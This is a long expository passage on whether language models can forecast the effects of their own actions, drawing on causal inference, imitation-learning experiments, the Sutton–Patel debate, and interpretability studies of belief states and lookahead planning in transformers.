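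Ortega and colleagues ran three games of twenty rounds with each method. When past pulls counted as the expert's, one imitator pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times and won five times, another mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and the third found the best arm. When past pulls counted as interventions, all three were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six games illustrate the difference but aren't much of a test. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran games of 2,000 steps on the same kind of problem, with many different settings and results averaged over 100 trials for each. The imitator that counted its own pulls as the expert's did fine in some settings. In others it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so even after 2,000 rounds of feedback it was right only a fifth of the time. A slight change in the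 settings could switch it between these outcomes. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

Swamy and colleagues also found that imitators recover in more settings when the expert makes more mistakes. This may be because frequent mistakes bring the table's 0.6 and 0.1 closer together, which makes a pull weaker evidence about which arm is best. Builders of self-driving cars have met what looks like the same problem in systems trained on human driving that simply repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration.

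A language model can make this error when it generates text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked about a research paper when it has no good information about the author. The sampler happens to draw "Maxwell" as the author's name. Because most people who name a paper's author in writing know who it was, the model may assign probabilities for the rest of the answer as though Maxwell were the author.

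This is a plausible explanation for some of the false statements that language models stick to, but the example is hypothetical. Ortega and colleagues open their report with another hypothetical example, a conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has told it that tacos are on the menu. Neither example shows how often real models make this mistake.

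### When seeing and doing agree

If the record of the box game had included $\Theta$, the problem would disappear. Each round would read something like "the prize is in box 1, the expert opens box 1, prize". Once the location is known, the expert's choice provides no further information about it, and

$$P(O \mid \Theta, A) = P(O \mid \Theta, do(A)).$$

The general rule is Pearl's back-door criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in terms of paths in a causal diagram. Roughly, observing an action and taking it lead to the same forecast if the history includes enough to account for every influence that the action and the outcome share. This holds, for example, if the history includes everything the expert relied on to choose the action.

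Even then, the record may not contain the answer. A perfect expert never opens box 2 when the prize is in box 1, so the record has no example of that combination, and the two sides of the equation are equal but unknown. An expert who occasionally picks the wrong box would supply the missing cases, so a record with some mistakes can be a better source for action-conditional prediction than one with none.

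Ortega and colleagues think the problem may be small in practice where observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden facts. This may often be true of text. A long email thread about a train booking usually includes the destination, date and budget, and the travel agent's replies depend on little else. If a model writes the agent's next reply and then treats it as evidence about the hidden facts, this introduces almost no error, because nearly all of those facts are already in the thread.

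In other kinds of text, though, the writer relied on something the text leaves out. A doctor's note that a patient was given morphine is evidence that the patient was in severe pain, because the doctor saw the patient, but the same note written by a language model is not evidence of anything about the patient. The hidden factor can also be the skill of whoever is acting. Douglas and colleagues use a three-card game to show that a model can misjudge its own future choices in that case.

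A long context that is mostly the model's own earlier output contains little information about the world and gives the model more to misread as evidence. Swamy and colleagues found that, on several simulated control tasks, imitators trained only on recordings did worse with access to the history than without it. For a language model, then, the gap between seeing and doing will vary from one text to the next, depending on how much of the context came from outside the model and how much those parts reveal about the world.

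### The same record from two different games

Even a very large record may not show what an action would do. Suppose that in a second version of the box game, the player opens a box first and a hidden mechanism then puts the prize into that box. The record would again be half "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize", but a blind choice would always win, so $P(\text{prize} \mid do(A{=}1))$ is 1 instead of 1/2. Ortega and colleagues make the same point by reversing the order of $\Theta$ and $A$ in their equations. A model of any size that saw only the record could not distinguish the two games, however many rounds it saw.

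In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this. They distinguish three layers of questions: what we would learn by seeing something, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. For almost all systems of causes, data from one layer leave questions at a higher layer without a unique answer. More computing power doesn't help, because the data don't contain the information needed.

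The theorem is about data alone, and causal assumptions can sometimes fill the gap. Pearl's example is the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Smokers get more lung cancer, but the tobacco industry's defenders suggested that a gene might cause both the craving to smoke and the disease. Data on smoking and cancer fit either explanation. But if both sides agree that smoking affects the lungs only through tar deposits, researchers who also measure the tar can calculate the effect of smoking without running an experiment or identifying the gene. That agreement is itself a causal claim and must come from something other than the data on smoking and cancer.

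### Training a model on its own choices

The alternative to making assumptions is to let the model act and to train it on what happens. Ortega and colleagues propose a way to do this when an expert is available:

1. The training program draws a task at random, such as "the prize is in box 2", and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, and the program draws the model's own action from those probabilities.
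3. The expert says what it would do in this situation. The model's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to that action, and the program then discards the expert's answer.
4. The environment responds to the model's own action, and the model's forecast of that response gets an ordinary log loss.

Ortega and colleagues call the error signal in step 3 counterfactual because it scores the model on what the expert would have done, not on what the model did. They call the signal in step 4 factual. Unlike teacher forcing, this method keeps the model's own action in the history, not the expert's.

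In the box game, the model now opens box 1 on a coin flip and finds a frog half the time. A forecast of "prize" with probability 1 has an infinite loss if a frog appears, while a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit every time, which is the lowest possible average. If there is a second round with the prize in the same place, the model learns to choose box 2 after finding a frog in box 1, because the expert always names the box with the prize. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model, trained until it stops improving, ends up with the probabilities that treat its past actions as interventions. This works because, as in a randomised trial, the choices don't depend on the hidden facts, so the training data no longer contain a false link between the two.

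The drawback is that the expert has to be present to comment on situations the model has created. Recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording, but the model opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what the model would have found. The program could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 2, but the prize was in box 2 that time, so that recording ends with a prize. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

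Douglas and colleagues showed that a model can become much less overconfident by training on its own games, without an expert. The game was to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the required positions were the same in every game, and five changed at random. They first trained a small transformer on recordings of experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock on the first attempt. The model could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the other five, and its forecasts still greatly overstated the chance that its guesses had opened the lock. The researchers measured this overconfidence as the divergence between the model's forecast and the truth, where 0 would be perfect. It fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the model on games it had played itself, with the failures marked as failures. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. It still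 had to guess the last five switches, but its forecasts reflected this much more closely.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that post-training may do something similar for chatbots, since it also trains a model on its own outputs. That is reasonable, but they tested only small models on simple games, and a human rater's judgment that an answer is helpful is less direct feedback than a padlock that stays shut.

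### What action-conditional prediction requires

These examples suggest that a system needs four things in order to forecast the effects of its own actions:

1. **Outputs marked as its own.** The system must be able to distinguish what it did from what it observed.
2. **Forecasts for options not taken.** It needs an estimate for each available action, including actions that never appear in its record in the current circumstances.
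3. **Actions treated as interventions.** Its own choice shouldn't change its estimate of anything that the choice didn't influence.
4. **Data or assumptions that make these forecasts learnable.** It needs either experience of acting, or records combined with enough knowledge of what causes what.

Marking outputs is hard for a plain sequence model because it handles every token the same way, whoever wrote it. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token and its intervened version, the one the model produces itself, as two different symbols. If each token can take two values, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories of three tokens, but $4^3 = 64$ once each token can be either the model's or somebody else's. The model has to learn the right continuation for all 64. In a conversation, the user or the model could produce almost any word, so a chatbot would need to learn most words in both versions.

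The brain seems to solve a similar problem when the body moves. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efferent copy, to the sensory system, which uses it to separate the effects of the person's own movement from changes in the outside world. Ortega and colleagues point out the parallel with interventions and mention the hypothesis that this copy explains why people can't tickle themselves. The parallel works best for marking outputs, because the copy lets the brain tell who caused a sensation. The brain still has to learn what sensation each command produces.

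Dennett's Popperian creatures forecast the results of options they don't take, and Pearl likewise treats this as what separates deliberate reasoners from trained animals. This is easy in the box game because there are only two boxes and their contents follow a simple rule. A speaker choosing among thousands of possible sentences has few past cases that exactly match any of them, so the forecasts have to come from general knowledge of how listeners respond.

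The requirement that actions count as interventions is the most disputed. Evidential decision theorists hold that we should judge an action by what it is evidence for, which seems to recommend the mistake in the box game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her both eat bananas and get migraines, though the bananas themselves are harmless. With the example's probabilities, her chance of a migraine is about 65 per cent on days when she eats a banana and 12 per cent on days when she doesn't. If she treats eating a banana as an intervention, the chance is 26 per cent either way, so she has no reason to avoid bananas. The simplest form of evidential decision theory still advises her not to eat them.

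A defender can reply that if Cheryl knows she is choosing deliberately, her choice isn't the result of a craving and so isn't evidence of a deficiency, in which case the two theories agree. The same reply works for the boxes. A model that takes into account that a coin chose the box gets 1/2 from ordinary conditioning, without any *do* symbol. On this view the original error was to leave out who chose and what they knew, so marking outputs correctly achieves much of what treating them as interventions would.

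Sometimes an agent's choice also really is evidence about something it doesn't cause. A program that plays a game against an exact copy of itself can infer the copy's move from its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, builds agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, partly so that they can use such evidence about other agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that researchers usually assume, without proof, that an agent that models its actions and observations together will fail.

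However, this doesn't make the cheeseburger example work. When a language model answers a question, the sampler draws each token at random from probabilities that depend only on the text so far. Given that text, the draw is independent of what is on the menu or who wrote the paper, so the answer should not change the probability of either.

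## Whether pretraining on text yields only passive prediction

The overconfidence in the box game came from learning from records of somebody else's actions, and pretraining is learning from records on an enormous scale. A short argument concludes that it can't produce anything beyond passive prediction:

1. The training text is fixed, so nothing the network outputs changes what it receives next.
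2. The loss therefore depends on how accurate the forecasts are, and never on whether an output had a good effect.
3. Training teaches a network only what the loss rewards.
4. So pretraining yields only passive prediction.

The first two premises follow from teacher forcing. A network can't get credit for a persuasive sentence or blame for a hurtful one, because it doesn't write any sentences during pretraining. By contrast, *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a paper on making language models learn more as children do, describes human language learning as combining prediction with signals from interaction.

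So the loss never measures effects, and the argument depends on whether training can teach only what the loss rewards.

### Sutton and Patel

In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Patel asked whether predicting the next token isn't already predicting what comes next, with an update when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is the model's goal, Sutton said that a real goal has to involve changing the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence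 them."

Sutton thinks language models lack a "transition model", meaning a belief about what would follow if you did one thing or another (action-conditional prediction). He thinks an agent learns this by doing things and seeing what happens.

Patel's best counterexample was that you can ask a language model how a user would reply to a message, and it will tell you. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well but denied that it had a prediction "in the substantive sense", because a different reply wouldn't surprise it or change it.

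I think Sutton's answer conflates having a forecast with learning from its failure. A weather forecaster who never revises her methods still forecasts rain. Within a conversation, a model's later probabilities do depend on an unexpected reply, because the reply is now part of the text. Sutton wants a lasting change in the weights. He is right that using a language model doesn't produce one, but that doesn't settle whether the model had forecast the reply.

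He is right that in a chatbot's own turn, the next token is what the model is going to say. But in pretraining, the network predicts both sides of recorded conversations, so it also learns to predict other people's replies.

Patel later reconsidered the interview in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He sympathetically restated Sutton's view that a true world model predicts how the environment changes in response to different actions, whereas a language model learns what a human would say next. He conceded that nobody specifically trains language models to model how their actions will affect the world. But he objected to defining "world model" by the process supposedly needed to build one, when the models have obviously acquired a lot of knowledge about the world.

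Patel also argued that imitation is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and gets a reward that depends on how well it predicted the true one. This comparison hurts his case more than it helps, because the episode ends before the token can have any effect. He argued more convincingly that imitation is a useful place to start. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, learned from human games before it improved on them, and Patel doubts that a model could have learned to solve Mathematical Olympiad problems from rewards alone. That is plausible, but Sutton could accept that later training can build on imitation and still say that pretraining by itself is passive.

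### What a forecast of a conversation contains

Patel's example of asking for the user's reply suggests a more basic objection to the argument. Text is full of actions followed by their results, such as a remark and the reply to it, or a command and the computer's output. A network that forecasts all of this text well has to forecast the results too.

Let $h$ be the text so far, $a$ a remark and $r$ the reply. Since next-token probabilities multiply into the probability of a whole passage,

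$$P(a, r \mid h) = P(a \mid h)\,P(r \mid h, a).$$

The last factor is a forecast of the reply given the remark. To forecast the reply to a different remark, one puts that remark in the text and runs the network again. In this sense, a joint distribution already includes conditional forecasts.

Suppose that the training text includes many emails between shops and customers whose parcels are late. The numbers below are invented.

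| Shop's message | Customer sends thanks | Customer complains again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Excuse | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Dividing by the row totals gives a 90 per cent chance of thanks after an apology and 30 per cent after an excuse. The network can lower its loss by learning this difference. If it ignored the shop's message and always assigned thanks a probability of 0.66, its average loss on the reply would be about 0.92 bits, against 0.63 bits if it took the message into account. So even if a network learns only what lowers its loss, it can learn what tends to follow an action.

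One limit on how much this gives the network is confounding, which also caused the trouble in the box game. If shops mostly apologise to customers who are friendly anyway, the 90 per cent figure overstates what an apology would achieve.

Rare actions are another problem. The network forecasts a reply to any remark, but an error in that forecast counts toward the loss only as often as the remark appears in the training text. If shops send some message once in 10,000 emails, and the network loses an extra 5 bits on the reply each time, its average loss rises by only 0.0005 bits per email. Measures of how well a model matches its training text also give rare remarks little weight. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) compares a model's continuations with the true ones over a window of many tokens, but averages over openings drawn from the training distribution. A model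 could therefore score almost perfectly on this measure and still forecast badly after a remark that hardly anyone makes. It may forecast well there too, by generalising from similar remarks, but a low loss doesn't guarantee it.

Sutton would add that text contains only people's reports of results. This is a fair complaint for physical actions, because writers exaggerate, leave things out and make things up. It is weaker for conversation, where the result of a remark is often another remark, and for computer logs, which contain the machine's actual output.

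*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), a philosophy paper, takes a position between Sutton's and Patel's. It accepts that language models don't fully capture the consequences of their actions, but conjectures that they can acquire part of the world model that people built by acting. People do the same when they learn from books about things they never check. The paper also compares a language model to a person who already knows the world and can talk sensibly in a closed room without interacting with anything outside. However, part of its case is that similar behaviour in similar environments implies similar internal models. That is doubtful in general, because Ann and Beth both carry umbrellas when it rains, but only one of them is thinking about staying dry.

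### Forecasting people who plan

Many writers choose their words by looking ahead. A novelist plants a clue in chapter 2 to set up the ending, and someone turning down an invitation softens the refusal because the host might be hurt. To predict such words well, a network may have to work out what the writer foresaw. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the point more generally in 2023, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

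To predict a chess grandmaster's next move beyond a certain level of accuracy, a commentator has to calculate variations herself, so the need for accurate forecasts can produce the skill of looking ahead. But she uses this skill to predict someone else's choice. If the grandmaster is tired and likely to blunder, the best forecast gives the blunder a high probability, even when the commentator can see a better move. Similarly, a network that models a writer's planning gets the lowest loss by reproducing the writer's plan, including its mistakes.

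A network can also predict what planners will do without planning itself. Good players' moves have patterns that it can learn without working out what the moves are for. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. As Millière and Buckner recount, the researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal state. When they altered its internal record of one square, its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. The network had therefore done much more than memorise lists of moves, but Millière and Buckner see no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a winning line. It might be applying a learned rule for what to play in each position, and later work suggests that it relies on a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. Experiments on language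 models are needed to show whether they look ahead, since what pretraining rewards is compatible with either answer.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

The claim that training teaches only what the loss rewards can also be read strictly to mean that a network trained to predict the next token learns only to predict the next token. People who call a chatbot "just a next-token predictor" usually mean something like this. Millière and Buckner object to inferring what a system does from its training objective, and they refer to an article by Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2025) that makes a similar objection by comparing training with natural selection. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it produced eyes and wings, and it would be odd to describe an eagle as just a reproducer.

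Direct evidence also weighs against the strict reading. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines how transformers come to compute things that don't help predict the immediate next token. Because a transformer's computation at later positions uses its internal representations at earlier ones, training the network to correct an error on the tenth word can change what it computes at the second. The paper uses this to explain features found in networks trained on simple functions, on Othello and on language.

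But those features aren't really useless, since they help predict some later token. The claim therefore holds only in a looser form, that pretraining teaches whatever helps predict any token in the text. That includes grammar, facts, people's motives and the usual results of their actions, but it doesn't obviously include choosing words for their effects.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of what models write when something goes wrong in an unusual way, defends its results against the same dismissal by comparing a model to a thermostat. A thermostat has a measurable response to temperature, even though it is only a strip of metal obeying physical laws. Likewise, a pattern in a model's output can be real even though the model produces it by next-token prediction. This is a good defence of behavioural findings, but it doesn't support crediting models with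 foresight, because nobody credits a thermostat's metal strip with foresight either. The study claims only that models react, and does not attribute cognition to them.

Some philosophers think that a network's training objective matters for what its internal states are about. On a common theory, a state represents something only if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying information about that thing. A frog's visual state represents flies, on this view, because that state evolved to respond to flies. Millière and Buckner report Butlin's (2021) argument that next-token prediction is the wrong sort of objective to give states a function concerning the world outside language. They also report Mollo and Millière's (2025) reply that post-training can supply this function when it favours factually accurate answers. Stoljar and Zhang (2025) go further and argue that language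 models can't think about bananas, because at best they draw conclusions about bananas from premises about the word "bananas".

If the theory of function is right, pretraining gives a network's forecast of an angry reply the function of predicting text, not of helping the network avoid angry replies. This seems a fair description of pretraining. But things often turn out to be useful for something other than what they were selected for, so this doesn't rule out the network later using the forecast to avoid such replies.

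### Beliefs about a hidden process

The most careful evidence of how much next-token training can teach comes from synthetic data, where researchers know exactly what there is to learn. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens.

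One of their illustrations is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random digit". An observer who arrives at an unknown point should give each state a probability of 1/3. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, and Bayes' rule updates it after every token:

- **Before any token**, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
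- **After seeing 1**, the belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). The 1 was either the fixed 1, with a random digit due next, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with a fixed 0 due next.
- **After seeing 1 and then 0**, the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The first and last beliefs give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the digits after it. Before any token, the chance that the next two digits are 0 and 0 is 1/6. After 1 and then 0, the chance is zero, because this process never emits three 0s in a row.

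A predictor that had to forecast only the next digit could treat the two situations as the same. But Shai and colleagues explain that once another token arrives, the difference will affect the next forecast, and a predictor that has discarded it will do worse. Predicting the next token as well as possible at every position therefore requires keeping whatever distinguishes one possible future from another. Mathematicians have proved this for recurrent networks, which carry a single internal state forward from token to token. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up, makes the stronger claim that transformers that minimise next-token loss must represent the distribution over the entire future.

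In the first experiment, the process had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs this process can produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 internal numbers at each position to the correct point in the triangle, and its outputs reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, which makes it unlikely that the map was flexible enough to produce any shape.

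The second process emits two random digits followed by a third that depends on both, and an observer can be in 36 belief states. Many of these give the same forecast of the next digit, so the experiment can test whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token forecasts. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For distances between next-token forecasts, the $R^2$ was 0.31. The network had learned more than it needed to forecast the next token at that moment, although no single layer fully represented the beliefs, which were spread over several.

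These were tiny networks with vocabularies of two or three tokens, and the experiment didn't test whether the networks used the beliefs. Later studies have addressed both limitations. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar structures in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, while it processed ordinary text. Of 13 candidates, 5 passed a test of whether the whole structure predicted the next token better than its best single component. Only one of those five also did well when he used it to steer the model's output, and it seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. He calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right, especially since randomly assembled structures steered the model about as well as most of the real candidates.

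The results are much clearer when the process is known. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Prediction errors fell quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, without any change to the weights. This counts against Sutton's claim that a language model makes no changes in response to what happens, at least within one context. The researchers could also read the correct beliefs from the models' internal states, with best $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, so the models were using this information. However, the researchers chose processes that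 the models could predict well, and the results were noticeably weaker for the smallest model.

The predictor does not act in any of these processes. The hidden states change in the same way whatever the transformer outputs, just as the tide did not depend on the output of Kelvin's machine. A transformer can track something it never sees, keep information about the distant future and update correctly on every token while still predicting passively. The depth of a forecast therefore does not show whether it concerns the predictor's own actions.

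One follow-up, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), does include actions in the data. The researchers simulated two agents, each with a hidden memory, whose actions were each other's inputs, and trained a transformer to predict the joint record. The transformer developed separate beliefs about the two agents, which the researchers could read out with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the transformer's forecasts moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct forecasts for the new belief. This kind of steering did not work for every process they tried, and all the networks were small.

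This resembles the shop and its customers, since the transformer has learned how each agent responds to the other. It is also a favourable case because the agents' memories start out unrelated. No hidden factor affects both one agent's action and the other's response, so a forecast learned by watching is also correct for an intervention. Ordinary text seldom guarantees this, and it often leaves out one side of an exchange. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions from the record in a related experiment, the transformers needed a more complicated internal representation in all ten comparisons. Even with the complete record, the transformer observes both agents but doesn't choose actions for either.

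### Forecasting results without choosing them

Pretraining can teach a network at least some of what follows from actions. The loss rewards forecasting recorded results, and experiments show that next-token training can produce accurate information about how agents respond to each other. If the argument from the training objective concludes that pretraining can't teach this, the conclusion is false, or at least much too strong. The argument does support the conclusion that pretraining doesn't train a network to choose outputs for their results, as the example of the late parcels shows.

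Let $q$ be the network's probabilities. The average loss on a message and its reply splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(a \mid h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(r \mid h, a)\big].$$

The first part is lowest when the network gives the apology a probability of 0.6 and the excuse 0.4, because shops send them at those rates. This part does not include customers' reactions. The second part is lowest when the network predicts thanks with probability 0.9 after an apology and 0.3 after an excuse.

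Suppose a network used its forecasts of the replies to favour the message that works better, giving the apology a probability of 0.9 and the excuse 0.1. Customers would be happier if someone sent its messages, but its average loss on the shop's message would rise from 0.97 to 1.42 bits, and training would push the probabilities back. Pretraining therefore penalises the network for choosing better messages than the writers did.

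A network can still use its forecast of the reply as a clue to what the shop will write. Shops generally prefer thanks to complaints, so information about what customers like helps to predict the message. If the email thread mentions that this customer hates apologies, a good predictor may lower the probability of an apology, as a shop that chose its words for their effects would. From outside, this could look just like consequence-based selection, but the network is trained to predict what the shop would do. If shops usually overlook such a remark and apologise anyway, the network minimises its loss by predicting the apology and the complaint that follows.

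## Evidence that language models look ahead within a text

Each loss in pretraining scores only the prediction of the next token. But correcting an error late in a text also changes what a transformer computes earlier in it, so next-token training can reward computation that helps predict tokens further ahead.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out as a formula. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and imagine that the computation at each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. A real network uses the same weights everywhere, so its update adds up the corrections to all the copies:

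$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ train the computation at position $i$ to improve the forecast made there, while those with $j > i$ train it to improve later forecasts. A passage with four positions has four terms with $j = i$ and six with $j > i$, so a good part of the training signal concerns later tokens.

That makes lookahead possible, but it doesn't show how much of it a trained network does. Wu et al. see two possible explanations for finding information about later tokens in a network's present state. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something that doesn't help predict the next token because it will help predict a later one. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help later too. In the text "37 plus 48 equals 85", a network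 that works out the sum while it reads "48" is pre-caching, because the next word is "equals" whatever the sum is. A network that registers at "plus" that the text is about arithmetic is leaving a breadcrumb, since this helps predict every word from there on.

### What happens without the signal from later tokens

Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations with what they call myopic training, which removes the terms with $j > i$. The network can still read its earlier states, but nothing trains those states to be useful later. If a myopically trained network does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one must have been pre-caching.

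They started with an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. At each position, the network received a random number $x$ and a flag. It had to output $x$ if the flag was off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if the flag was on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer, so the efficient method is to compute each sine as its number arrives, before it is needed. With ordinary training, the network learned this method even when the flag was on only 1 per cent of the time, so that about nine in ten of the sines were never used. At that frequency, its error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero.

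On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter network with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on passages of 64 tokens. Its average loss was 3.28, and the myopic version's was 3.40. A third version, which couldn't read anything before the current token, had a loss of 5.33. Reading the earlier text therefore reduced the loss by 2.05, and pre-caching accounted for only about 6 per cent of that. In 2024 the evidence favoured breadcrumbs for small models. However, the same paper found that the gap between ordinary and myopic versions grew with size across a family of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so this might not hold for larger models. Because the passages were only 64 tokens long, the experiment also couldn't detect preparation for anything several paragraphs away.

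Breadcrumbs require only passive prediction. The network that stores a sine isn't forecasting anything by doing so, although pre-caching sounds more like foresight. An animal that stores fat for a winter it has never seen may likewise predict nothing. To place a network higher in the four stages, which run from passive prediction to selecting by consequences, we need evidence that it represents a later token and that this representation changes what it writes now.

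### Reading later tokens from the present state

Researchers usually look for such representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal state. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes on general text. They let models continue 1,200 passages, trained probes on 1,000 of them to predict the token $k$ places ahead, and tested the probes on the rest. The baseline predicted tokens using only how common each one is. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than the baseline at any layer of the three models tested.

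This is a strict test. The probe has to identify the exact token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, so it would miss a vaguer forecast, such as what the next paragraph is about. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for that instead. They took the state of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, at the break between two paragraphs. In one method they put the state into a copy of the model that had seen no other text, and let the copy write. In another they trained a linear map from the state to a summary vector, which a separate program turned back into text. They then scored how similar the result was to the paragraph that the model had really written:

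| Source of the text | Similarity to the real next paragraph |
|---|---|
| Copy with no information | 0.20 |
| Copy given the state at the break | 0.43 |
| Copy given the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the state | 0.55 |
| Model given the whole preceding text | 0.82 |

So the state at the break gives roughly as much information as seeing five tokens ahead. From that state, the linear map got at least the general subject area right 76 per cent of the time, but it reproduced details with supporting facts only 3 per cent of the time. An attempt to recover an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt was even less successful. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the next topic was nearly absent a few tokens before the break and appeared at the break.

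Pochinkov and colleagues call this planning, which they define as the presence of recoverable information about content that the model hasn't written yet. That definition includes predictions that have no effect on what the model writes. Both sets of probes show passive prediction, and only a short way ahead.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that the range is short because a human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model. On their account, the model is uncertain at first what kind of response the prompt calls for, so it relies on its general tendencies. As its own output accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and its forecasts become more stable.

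They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, write 69 sequences of 60 random guesses at people's heights, and fitted a regression to predict later numbers from the models' internal states. The fit fell sharply with distance. But for tokens eight places ahead, it improved as the sequence went on, to an $R^2$ of nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. This fits their account, but repetition could also explain it. The models always wrote their most probable token, which often leads to repetitive patterns, and such patterns would make later numbers easy to predict from earlier ones.

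In a second experiment, the models saw 64 integers drawn at random around a fixed mean and had to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, the false first step of the title, and its later numbers drifted toward the right value. When Yan and colleagues then gave Llama its own 64 numbers as the starting series, its first number averaged 9.4. Using the model's own numbers didn't help reliably. It made Llama's first number worse when the true mean was −30, and none of the seven changes for Qwen was statistically significant. These results concern the model's forecasts of its own output but don't show that the forecasts influence that output, so they too support only passive prediction.

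### Later words that shape earlier ones

The best-known evidence that language models look ahead comes from a rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit".

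When the model wrote the second line of the rhyming couplet, which ended in "rabbit", it might have chosen plausible words one at a time and picked a rhyme only at the last one, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written toward it. Lindsey and colleagues separated the model's internal state into features, components that tend to become active for a particular word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead.

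The intervention is better evidence than a probe because it tests whether the forecast affects behaviour, as Rosen's definition of anticipation requires. When the researchers changed the forecast, the model wrote a different line that led up to the new ending. A representation of a later word was therefore influencing the words before it, which is more than passive prediction.

Of the four stages, forecast-guided preparation is the closest but imperfect match. Someone who takes an umbrella has no influence on the rain, whereas the model itself will write "rabbit", so the feature is more like an intention than a weather forecast. The experiment doesn't show selection by consequences, however. Two candidate words were active, but there is no evidence that the model compared the lines they would lead to. The features may have had different strengths, so that removing the stronger one let the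 other determine the word.

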